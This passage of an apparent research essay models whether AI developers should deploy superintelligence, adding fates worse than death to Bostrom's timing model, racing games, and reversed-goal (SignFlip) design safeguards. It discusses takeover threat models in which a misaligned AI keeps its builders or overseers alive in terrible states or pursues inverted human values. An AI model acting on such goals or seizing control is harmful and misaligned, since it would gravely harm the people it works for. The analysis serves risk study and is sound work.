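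People have given much higher ratios when asked what they would choose to do. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and none would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. Reluctance to hurt a stranger may explain much of this, and it would not apply to a developer gambling with their own life.

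The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst case* reports two more small surveys. In a pilot by Caviola's group, 172 people wanted an average of about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years of their own, and about 45% said no number of years would be enough. The center campaigns for giving priority to the worst outcomes, and Tomasik's sample was small. But his question is the closest to the developer's gamble, because the same person would get both the suffering and the reward.

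Some philosophers also think that suffering can be so deep that no amount of wellbeing makes up for it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that several plausible principles for comparing populations together imply this view. A developer who believed this about their own life could not give L any finite value. Any chance of such an outcome would then outweigh every possible gain, unless there is a limit to how much any outcome can count.

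### Applying the ratings to AI

Most time trade-off studies cover 10 or 20 years. Extending their results to centuries requires assuming that a year in a given state is worth the same however long the state lasts. Attema and colleagues found mixed evidence on this, with some tendency for values to fall as the period grows. In a recent interview study of Australian adults, *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, almost half of the participants would rather live in some very poor state than die at once, but preferred less time in it to more. They could tolerate it for three months to two years, depending on the person. A state might therefore have a positive value at first and a negative one later, which a ten-year average would hide.

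People may also care less about distant years than near ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless series of years valued at −1 adds up to a loss of only about 33 QALYs, so duration no longer dominates the total. The same rate would reduce the value of 1,400 good years to about 33 QALYs. Discounting therefore gives a developer no reason to ignore the targeted outcome while counting the full length of the successful one.

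The questionnaire also leaves out much of what could make a targeted outcome bad, including captivity, isolation and being unable to end one's situation. Circumstances like these can change how people rate the same symptoms. In *Does context matter*, British respondents considered 12.2% of health states worse than death when they knew nothing else about the situation, and 24.6% when they learned that the person had three months to live and limited support.

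Outsiders' ratings can also be too low, as the Swedish survey and other research suggest. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke* cites Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews with 153 disabled people, in which 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation, and Their Implications*, a paper on patients who are conscious but cannot show it by moving, concludes that the main explanation cannot be that disabled people exaggerate how well they are doing. Healthy people concentrate on what a disability would change and underestimate how well people adapt.

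A value of −0.567 is a statistical estimate from the answers of people who mostly imagined the state, and it doesn't describe what any particular patient feels. None of these ratings shows that anyone's present life is not worth living or justifies overruling a person who values their own life.

Whether a target could adapt as patients do would depend partly on why the AI was keeping them alive. If it wanted signs of approval, it would have no reason to stop its overseers from adapting, and might help them. An AI that pursued the reverse of human values would have strong reason to prevent adaptation. Outsiders could therefore rate the first outcome too low and the second far too high.

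### Three illustrative sizes of loss

No study measures L for an outcome of this kind, but three illustrative values are enough to show how it affects the gamble. The same L can come from long duration, great severity or both.

| Illustrative L (QALYs) | Duration if each year has a weight of −1 | Weight per year if the state lasts 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1,400 years | −1 |
| 140,000 | 140,000 years | −100 |
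| 14 million | 14 million years | −10,000 |

An L of 1,400 describes a future that lasts as long as the successful one in Bostrom's model and is as bad as that one is good. A developer who accepted this value would see 1,400 good years followed by 1,400 bad ones as no better than dying today. The developer could reach an L of 140,000 by keeping the same duration and deciding that it takes 100 good years to balance each bad one, the ratio from the pilot on creating a new world. An L of 14 million could come from the same ratio and a duration of 140,000 years.

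## Calculating whether to deploy now, later or never

A developer who has even rough values for s and L can put them into the gamble and see whether the answer changes. So far the gamble has had two options, launching a superintelligence at once or never launching one. But most real decisions at an AI company are about timing, which is also the main subject of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

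### When to launch if failure means death

He starts from the two-outcome model, in which launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below about 97%. He then assumes that life after the launch could be better as well as longer. If each year after the launch is worth two present years, the limit rises to almost 99%. Quality makes more difference when life after the launch is shorter. If it lasts 60 years instead of 1,400, doubling its quality raises the limit from 33% to 67%.

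Next he allows for safety work. Suppose researchers reduce the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In the model, a person's chance of dying is 2.5% a year before the launch (1/40) and about 0.07% a year after it (1/1,400). Call these rates m0 and m1, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level of risk at which a person does best to launch:

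p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

While the risk is above p*, waiting a little longer raises expected value. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. A person who starts with a 50% risk should wait a little over nine years, until the risk falls to p*, and then accept it.

The wait is shorter if safety work goes much faster or much slower. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the same person waits less than two years, because the risk soon drops to 1%. If it falls by 1% a year, they launch immediately and accept the 50% risk, since they would probably die of something else before the launch became much safer.

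These results assume that a year is worth the same whenever it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a launch have a present value of about 33 years, and the 40 years without one have a present value of 18. The limit in the two-outcome model drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting usually favours a later launch, but Bostrom finds that it can favour an earlier one if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants that life to start soon.

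He also doubts that most people would value a 1,400-year life at exactly 35 times a 40-year one. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. A concave utility function represents this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. His main version raises a person's total QALYs to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies of how people trade off years of life. In the two-outcome case, this lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

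His later versions let the speed of safety work vary. Once a company has a system that is ready to launch, researchers can test it directly and use it in their safety work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting a system ready quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before launching it.

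In one version the company also runs safety tests during the pause, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly good one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system passes repeatedly and to wait if it fails.

Bostrom states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date alone, and a bungled pause could push development into military projects or less cautious countries.

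### Adding an outcome below death

Even with these refinements, failure still means death, which is the worst outcome a launch can have for a person anywhere in the paper or its appendices.

Bostrom treats possible survival under a misaligned AI as a reason to accept more risk. His 97% is the tolerable chance of extinction. He says the tolerable chance of misalignment is higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. The possibility of survival justifies more risk only if the survivors would rather be alive than dead.

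To include the targeted outcome, keep his inputs and give that outcome a value of −L. Launching then beats never launching if

(1 − p − s) × V1 − s × L > V0.

Solving for s gives the highest probability of the targeted outcome that a self-interested developer could accept:

s < ((1 − p) × V1 − V0) / (V1 + L).

At p = 10%, the top line is 1,260 − 40 = 1,220. The figures below follow from Bostrom's inputs and the three illustrative losses, and none of them comes from his paper.

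| L (QALYs) | Limit on s when p = 10% | Increase in p that does as much harm as a 0.001-point increase in s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 44% | 0.002 points |
| 140,000 | 0.9% | 0.1 points |
| 14 million | 1 in 11,500 | 10 points |

With the smallest loss, never launching is the better choice only if the developer thinks the targeted outcome is almost as likely as not. With the largest loss, a chance of one in ten thousand is enough.

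If a developer used Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 as s, L would have to exceed about 36.6 million QALYs to rule out launching. Applying his factor of ten in either direction moves that threshold to 3.7 million or 366 million. His estimate covers only an AI that pursues the reverse of human values, so it is just a stand-in for s.

By comparison, p matters little here. At L = 14 million, raising p from 10% to 50% only tightens the limit on s from 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 21,000. Two developers could disagree about whether the risk of death is 10% or 50% and still reach the same decision, while different unstated guesses about s could lead them to opposite decisions.

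Discounting gives different results for cases with the same L in the table. An L of 14 million can mean 14 million years at a weight of −1, or 1,400 years at a weight of −10,000. At 3% a year, the first loss shrinks to about 33 discounted QALYs, and the limit on s is about 17%. The second is still about 333,000, and because discounting also reduces the prize, the limit tightens to 1 in 30,000. An impatient developer can therefore give little weight to a loss that is large because it lasts a long time, but has more reason than a patient one to avoid a loss that is large because each year is very bad.

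### What one more year costs

A developer choosing between launching and never launching weighs the entire gain against the entire expected loss, and a gain of 1,400 years can outweigh a large expected loss. If the choice is whether to wait another year, the developer weighs only what a year's delay would lose against the risk it would remove. Both amounts are small, and the reduction in the risk of the targeted outcome can easily be the larger one.

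Take a healthy developer with a 0.15% chance of dying in the coming year, roughly twice the rate that Bostrom gives for healthy people aged 20 to 25. At p = 10% and with s close to zero, a launch is worth about 1,260 QALYs to them. By waiting a year, they risk dying before it happens, which costs 0.0015 × 1,260, or about 1.9 QALYs. They also get to live through the year of waiting, and because the 1,400 years begin only at the launch, this adds one QALY. The net cost is

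0.0015 × 1,260 − 1 ≈ 0.9 QALYs.

Suppose the company uses the year to make the system safer. Cutting p by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%, gains the developer 0.001 × 1,400 = 1.4 QALYs. Cutting s by the same amount gains 0.001 × (1,400 + L), which is 2.8 QALYs at L = 1,400. Either gain would outweigh the developer's loss from the delay. At L = 140,000, the same cut in s would gain 141 QALYs, if s were at least 0.1% to begin with.

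A much smaller s can still matter. If s is 1 in 30,000 and L is 14 million, the targeted outcome takes about 467 QALYs off the value of launching, which leaves 793. That is far more than the 40 from never launching, so launching is still the better choice of the two.

But waiting a year now loses the developer only about 0.2 QALYs, partly because the outcome they might miss is less valuable. If the year's work reduced s by a tenth, to 1 in 33,000, it would gain them about 47 QALYs. Even if a developer can rightly ignore the targeted outcome when deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all, they may still need to consider it when deciding whether to wait.

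I find this the most useful result of the calculation, but it depends on the delay reducing s, which time alone does not do. A company might spend the year teaching its system more about human values, which could lower the risk of death but make a near miss more likely. At L = 140,000, a one-point cut in p is worthless if it raises s by more than about 0.01 points. A safety test designed to detect whether a system would kill people might not detect whether it would keep some of them in a terrible state.

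The result also depends on who is choosing. Bostrom's average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so they would lose about 30 QALYs by waiting a year, compared with 0.9 for the healthy developer. To make up for that loss, the delay would have to reduce p by more than two percentage points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the developer. Someone with a yearly risk of death below about 0.08% would gain from waiting even if nobody did any safety work.

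His model gets the 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, so that someone with 40 years left is as likely to die this year as in any later year. In reality, people who can expect to live for decades rarely die in the next few years. The model therefore overstates what a young developer loses through a short delay, and understates the loss for someone very old or sick. Bostrom accepts that the young and healthy can wait longer, and that people who are old, ill or miserable should prefer an earlier launch.

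He also worries that deployment could be postponed endlessly if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each group could sensibly prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference might have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body.

### Curved utility has no value for a negative life

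The calculations above weight every QALY equally. A developer who prefers Bostrom's concave utility function can't apply it when the total falls below zero, because a negative number raised to the power 0.74 is not a real number. Anyone who adds the targeted outcome therefore has to choose how the function should value totals worse than death, and the data used to estimate the exponent don't determine that choice.

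One option is to mirror the curve, so that a loss of 1,400 QALYs is as bad as a gain of 1,400 is good. Each further year in a terrible state then counts for less than the one before, which reduces the weight of very large losses. Another option is to measure every outcome from the worst one, so that the targeted outcome becomes zero and death becomes L. This keeps the formula working, but if L is enormous, the curve is almost straight between death and a 1,400-year life. The reluctance to gamble with one's life, which the curve was meant to represent, then almost disappears.

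The third option is the exponential function that Bostrom uses as a check on his main results:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx)) / κ, with κ about 0.004.

It accepts negative totals, but their weight grows very quickly with their size. A total of −1,400 counts for about 270 times as much as a total of +1,400. He fitted κ to discounted totals of around 65 QALYs, so a developer who used it for losses of this size would be going far beyond its intended use.

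| Treatment of totals below zero | Limit on s, L = 1,400 | Limit on s, L = 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| No curve | 44% | 1 in 11,500 |
| Mirrored curve | 41% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Curve measured from the worst outcome | 35% | 1 in 15,500 |
| Exponential curve | 0.3% | Practically zero |

All four rows assume p = 10%. All three curves represent a reluctance to gamble with one's life when the outcomes are better than death, but they differ so much for outcomes worse than death that the choice of curve can determine the decision. We therefore can't infer how developers would weigh a fate worse than death just because they say they are "risk-averse".

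### Objections to the calculation

Readers of Bostrom's paper soon noticed that it leaves out anything worse than death. In an online discussion, one reader argued that the paper considers ordinary lives, long lives and universal death but neglects a fourth outcome, in which AI makes things much worse than if everyone died. Their main example was inescapable servitude under powerful people who had aligned an AI to themselves.

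Another reader replied that rulers would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. The first reader answered that rulers want to feel dominant, which does not depend on economics.

Another defence was that the paper excludes such outcomes on purpose. Bostrom considers only "mundane" factors, which most educated people would not find outlandish once they accept the technology. He sets aside "arcane" ones, such as simulations, aliens, digital minds and trade between superintelligences. That would exclude some ways of becoming a target, such as threats between rival AIs or the mistreatment of a digital copy.

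Cruelty by a human ruler seems harder to call arcane, since it requires no more speculative medicine than a 1,400-year life does. An author may limit a paper's scope, but a developer who launches would still face the outcomes that are awkward to model.

Servitude also exposes a problem with adding up QALYs. Suppose a developer gave life under such a ruler a weight of 0.1, barely better than death. Over 1,400 years, that comes to 140 QALYs, more than three times the total for an ordinary remaining life of 40 good years, so the developer should prefer the servitude. I doubt many developers would accept that, which suggests that adding up QALYs can mislead even when no outcome is worse than death.

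In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks the paper on broader grounds. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic: advancing the bold claim that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, then retreating when challenged to the more modest claim that this follows from considering the interests of people alive today. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

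The warning against drawing policy from the model is explicit, so I think the charge of deniability is too harsh. But Haggstrom also dreads the paper reaching policymakers and fears it will encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who Haggstrom believes already wants to press ahead at full speed.

He also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of death in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and that few would answer even 1%. The omission matters even in a purely personal calculation, because a developer may want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue, and a sum of the developer's own life-years leaves that out.

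Haggstrom also objects that a company launching a superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, unlike a heart patient, who chooses the operation only for themselves. He admits that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

A developer's personal expected-value calculation cannot settle this objection, because it does not test whether the developer may expose others to the risk. It can also give the same result for very different cases. Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose one plan carries a 97% chance that everyone dies, and another is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. A developer who did not know which group they would be in would have the same personal expected value under both plans.

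### Models that count humanity's survival or wealth

Other models of the same decision give very different limits on p, depending on what one counts. Bostrom cites a 2021 timing model by Binder that weighs the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from other causes. Launching can protect humanity from the background risk, but waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer. The best time to launch is when a little more waiting would add as much risk from other causes as it would remove from the launch.

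Suppose that the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if the launch happens once its risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Using the average person's 2.5% annual chance of dying instead of the extinction risk raises this threshold to about 19%, as in the earlier example. Reducing the launch risk from 19% to 0.9% would take almost 29 more years of safety work.

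A safety technique that cuts the risk from 25% to 15% can do harm in that gap, because a self-interested developer who would have waited may now launch, even though the risk is still far too high for humanity as a whole. For the healthy developer with a 0.15% chance of dying, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.4%, close to humanity's. That limit would hold only while the developer stayed young and healthy, but it suggests that the conflict between a developer's own interest and everyone else's depends partly on age.

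This kind of model divides futures into those where humanity survives and those where it does not. It has no separate category for the targeted outcome, which could occur while humanity was otherwise doing well.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, value the future through consumption instead of years of life. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares a world without an AI takeover, where the economy grows by 1.75% a year, with one where an AI runs a much faster-growing economy but might wipe out humanity. If C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live, the planner's utility is

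u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where a higher θ means greater aversion to risk. At θ = 2 this simplifies to 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1 however rich people become.

With θ = 2, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year under AI, the planner should accept the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 1 in 100,000. At θ = 1, where the value of extra wealth has no ceiling, the limit in a nearly identical case is about 45%. Even then, Growiec and Prettner calculate that the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They prefer values of θ above 1, which they consider closer to most estimates of how people behave.

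The contrast with 97% comes mostly from the benefits each model assumes. In Bostrom's model, a launch gives existing people 35 times as many years of life, and utility rises without limit as years are added. Growiec and Prettner's model includes no such extension of individual lives, only more consumption for people who may already have enough. A developer who mainly hopes to become rich should therefore accept much less risk than one who hopes to avoid dying of old age.

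Growiec and Prettner also exclude outcomes worse than death. They assume that C never falls below 1 because utility drops to zero at death. They list suffering in a dystopia under AI rule as a possible side effect of growth, but in their equations such effects raise the chance of extinction and never make life worse than death.

Their function could represent worse outcomes than that. At θ = 2, C = 0.01 gives a utility of −99, so if an AI somehow kept a person alive at that level, one such year would cancel at least 99 of the best possible years. Because the function limits gains but not losses, even a tiny s would matter. However, the formula only covers consumption, and many other things could make a target's life bad.

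The planner is also hypothetical. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the real decision. They think these people's public appearances and careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that some may launch because they feel forced to by competitors.

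## Choosing under competition: racing, leaving the project or changing the design

The more dangerous a technology is, the less reason people have to build or use it. If nothing else mattered, AI companies would avoid a system that might keep its makers alive in a state worse than death, even without outside pressure.

Competition can outweigh that reason. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers on patrol because an enemy could not easily destroy them in the air. Officials judged this advantage worth the risk of accidents. Several of the bombers crashed, one of them in Greenland in 1968. None of the crashes set off a nuclear explosion, and the country later relied on missiles and submarines. But for years it had endangered its own people, and Danes who had no say, to keep up with a rival.

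A developer can want humanity to survive and still do work that endangers it. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), by Katja Grace, explains this partly by how little such a risk can matter to the developer personally compared with the benefits. In one of her examples, someone must either deploy the largest model so far or try to stop the project. They see a 1% chance that this model threatens humanity. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. A 1% risk of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a 10% risk of losing their career, and stopping the project would badly damage their career.

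The case for going ahead gets stronger if the person thinks somebody else will do the same work anyway. On that view, an engineer who quits changes the risk only by the difference between their work and their replacement's. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who reasons this way. The researcher thinks OpenAI will probably destroy the world even without them, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down, so they may as well take the large salary. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains some of what happens at AI companies, though less than cynics suppose. Elon Musk, who warned about AI before starting an AI company, said in June 2025 that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

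That reasoning assumes a developer will suffer the same fate whoever builds the AI. This is true if the AI kills everyone, but not if it singles out the people who trained it, because a developer who stays away isn't one of them. So the fear of being singled out gives a selfish developer a reason to leave, even if the company can replace them the next day.

### What one person stands to gain

Three cases show how much these differences matter. In each, L is 1,400, the smallest of the illustrative losses, and a successful launch is again worth 1,400 QALYs and death zero.

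Take a staff researcher who finds and fixes a flaw, and so turns a one-in-a-million chance of the targeted outcome into a one-in-a-million chance of success. They gain the good years and also avoid the loss below death:

0.000001 × (1,400 + 1,400) = 0.0028 years, or about one day.

An executive who does the same for one percentage point, perhaps by postponing a launch until the company has redesigned the system, gains

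0.01 × (1,400 + 1,400) = 28 years.

Now take a staff member who leaves the company, and so escapes a 1-in-10,000 chance that the AI singles them out. Their departure doesn't make the launch any more likely to succeed. If the AI would have killed everyone except the builders it kept, leaving turns a target into a casualty. The former employee dies with everyone else and avoids only the loss below death, so leaving is worth L instead of V1 + L:

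0.0001 × 1,400 = 0.14 years, or about 50 days.

| Change | Gain at L = 1,400 | Gain at L = 140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member turns a one-in-a-million chance of the targeted outcome into success | 1 day | 52 days |
| Executive does the same for one percentage point | 28 years | 1,414 years |
| Staff member escapes a 1-in-10,000 chance of being singled out | 51 days | 14 years |

A researcher would not give up a week of evenings to gain only a day. But suppose a thousand colleagues face the same danger, and each could remove another one-in-a-million chance of it by working a week of evenings. If they all did so, each would give up a week of evenings and gain about 1,000 days. A selfish researcher would still prefer to let the others do the work. Someone with authority over all thousand can solve this by making the work part of everyone's job.

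The executive's expected gain of 28 years depends on their company launching first. If a competitor with an equally dangerous system has a two-in-three chance of launching first, the expected gain drops to about nine years. At L = 140,000, an executive who thought the targeted outcome had a 1% chance should not launch, since the earlier formula gives a limit of 0.9%.

### When leaving helps

At L = 1,400, leaving gains an employee about 50 days, which may not be enough to make them resign. If a job at an AI company makes ten years of life 5% better, it is worth half a QALY, or about 180 days. A selfish employee would therefore stay at L = 1,400 but leave at L = 140,000, where leaving gains them 14 years. If the AI mistreated its builders while everyone else flourished, leaving would be worth more, because a former employee would also get the good years. At L = 1,400, this would double the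 gain to about 100 days.

Leaving doesn't protect a developer from an AI that targets everybody, such as one that pursues the reverse of human values. It may also come too late. An AI that learned during training to value particular people's approval could still seek it after they resigned, and an AI that imitated human grudges could hold one against a former employee. A public resignation might even increase the danger from a vengeful human ruler. Someone who moves to a competing laboratory may just be exposed to the risks from that laboratory's AI instead.

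A person's risk of a fate worse than death can depend more on their role than on their employer. Someone who moves from rating a model's answers to negotiating electricity contracts might avoid becoming the object of the model's goal while keeping their salary. But a careful researcher who leaves the project may be replaced by someone less careful. If that makes a bad outcome more likely, and the outcome would affect the researcher whether or not they stayed, leaving makes them worse off.

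### How a shared loss affects a race

Executives have far more influence than their staff, but they also have rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

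A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same z. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e more to it than a rival's success, but the winner's AI works only with probability z, so the cut gains the team ε × ze/µ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

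z = µ / (en),

or z = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses z = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, it does so 80% of the time.

A disaster has a value of zero here, like death in Bostrom's timing model. To allow for something worse, give it a value of −D. The extra risk now costs a team ε(1 + D)/n, and the result becomes

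z = µ(1 + D) / (en).

At D = 1, a disaster is as much worse than death as success is better than death. Both teams then choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. With five teams, it falls from 80% to 60%. D is an average over all disasters, so it can reach 1 even if few of them leave the decision-maker alive. For D to reach 1, one disaster in a hundred would have to leave the decision-maker alive if L = 140,000, and all of them would have to if L = 1,400.

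This calculation, which goes beyond the paper, assumes that every team counts the loss. If only one of the two teams does, it chooses a safety level of 0.78 and wins about 40% of the time. Its rival counts only death, but still raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.68 because it now wins more often and is therefore more likely to face the results of its own shortcuts. The chance of disaster falls considerably, to 28%, but the less cautious team becomes more likely to win.

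The benefit is smaller when each team knows how capable the other is. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. With e = 1 and µ = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if the teams count only death, and from zero to 42% if both use D = 1. Armstrong and colleagues present this as a case where having more information is harmful.

A more recent model supports the opposite advice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after AI executives called for slower development, models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading system gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms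 can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In that middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. The two models give different results about information because teams in the older one choose their safety level once, whereas firms in the newer one can respond to what they see.

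In the model, the only losses firms count are lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms also counted losses to society, they could slow down together more easily and would race under fewer conditions. An executive's fear of a fate worse than death should have a similar effect if it influences what the firm does.

Some of the danger might fall only on the company that takes the risk, for example if an AI targets its own builders. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game with such a private risk. If two developers play safe, each expects 59 points. If only one plays unsafe, it expects 121.6 points times its chance of avoiding a private disaster, and the safe developer expects 5.4. If both play unsafe, each expects 68 points times that chance.

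If developers must always play safe or always play unsafe, mutual safety is an equilibrium once the private risk reaches about 52%, and the only equilibrium above 92%. These thresholds are for a disaster in which a developer loses all its winnings but nothing more. If a disaster also left the developer at -121.6 points, as far below zero as the best result is above it, the thresholds would fall to about 26% and 33%. A further private loss can therefore make safety attractive at much lower levels of risk, but these are still far higher than most of the estimates of s discussed earlier.

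### When a rival's victory looks worse than death

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), likewise assumes that losing the race is better than a shared disaster. But a developer who expects a rival to rule permanently and mistreat its defeated competitors might regard the rival's victory as a fate worse than death.

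Let R be how far a rival's victory would leave them below death, on the same scale as D. Then e = 1 + R, and the safety level becomes

z = µ(1 + D) / ((1 + R)n).

With two teams and µ = 1, setting D to 1 produced complete safety. If R is also 1, fear of the rival cancels fear of the AI, so each team returns to z = 0.5 and the chance of disaster returns to 50%. A developer in this position could sincerely describe racing as the cautious choice.

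When two competing teams cut their safety by the same amount, each still wins half the time, and the only change is that the winner's AI is more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They deny that the real situation has this structure, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

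In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the same concern to the United States and China. Some people believe that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the world. A country that starts a race out of this fear might not win it. The race could also cause a war, or end with neither side in control of its AI. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

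The atomic bomb raised such a fear earlier. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but according to Stafford and colleagues, physicists kept worrying until the Trinity test in July 1945. The United States had pursued the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

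A developer should therefore examine R as carefully as s. For most staff, a competitor's success would mean less money and prestige. If e is only 0.2, the two-team model predicts complete safety even if the teams consider nothing worse than death. R becomes large only if a rival could take lasting control, would want to harm this developer in particular, and could do so only by winning.

### Keeping the design away from the worst outcomes

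A developer who stays can also try to change what the company builds. Yudkowsky's principle of separation from hyperexistential risk would keep designs well away from cases like SignFlip, in which one small fault turns an AI that pursues human values (V) into one that pursues −V.

Engineers usually accept being one small error away from a bad result. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 differs only slightly from one that gives −34, and its makers simply try to prevent the error. Trying to prevent errors may also be the best anyone can do about extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world could probably destroy it if its safeguards failed. Fates worse than death are a narrower range of outcomes, so a company may be able to leave them out of the AI's goal and still have a useful system.

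The makers could add a decoy to V, a harmless event rated as the worst thing that could happen, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. An AI with a reversed goal would then fill the universe with these pieces of paper, and a rival trying to threaten the AI would threaten to print some. But an AI still pursuing V correctly would notice that nobody had any reason to make them except that its goal rated them so badly, and it could protect itself by deleting the decoy from its successor's goal. The makers might be able to fix this by choosing an event that would happen now and then anyway, and rating it so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing it.

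A more thorough solution is to leave V out of the system. The first powerful AIs would do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those their operators had approved. The people training them could label death and anything worse as simply "bad", so the goal would not rank these outcomes against each other. If that goal were reversed, the AI could still kill everyone, but it would not be directed towards what people dread most.

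Reducing Suffering considers another way to make a reversed goal less harmful. If an AI valued happiness and gave no weight to suffering, a sign flip would make it minimise happiness but not create suffering. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for the moral view that suffering doesn't matter.

The principle is hard to apply to language models because they learn what people fear from human writing. But a company still decides what to reward. A grader that only marks answers as acceptable or unacceptable gives the model less information about the worst outcomes than one that ranks answers from best to worst. If a bug reversed the grader, the first kind would train the model to produce anything unacceptable, while the second would train it towards the worst answers.

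This protection could raise the risk of death, because an AI whose goal contains less about human values may be more likely to kill people through indifference. A developer who counts L may still accept a higher p in return for a lower s at the rates worked out earlier, whereas one who fears only death would not.

### Partial alignment and near misses

The danger of a near miss also makes it harder to say how much alignment work is enough. Tomasik compares the problem to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. If nobody worked on alignment, the risk of a near miss would be close to zero, because an AI's goal would probably have nothing to do with human values. The risk would also be zero if the work succeeded perfectly, and it peaks somewhere in between. More alignment work increases the risk before the peak and reduces it after, and nobody knows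 which side current research is on.

The curve covers only near misses and leaves out the suffering that an indifferent AI might cause by simulating people for its own purposes. Reducing Suffering suggests that an AI with most human values might at least avoid the worst of this suffering. Tomasik has no firm view on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall.

A developer's own risk could follow a different curve. Many near misses would harm only new minds, so they would raise Tomasik's curve but not s. But the danger from a cruel human ruler may keep growing as AIs get better at obeying orders, and even perfect obedience would not bring s back to zero.

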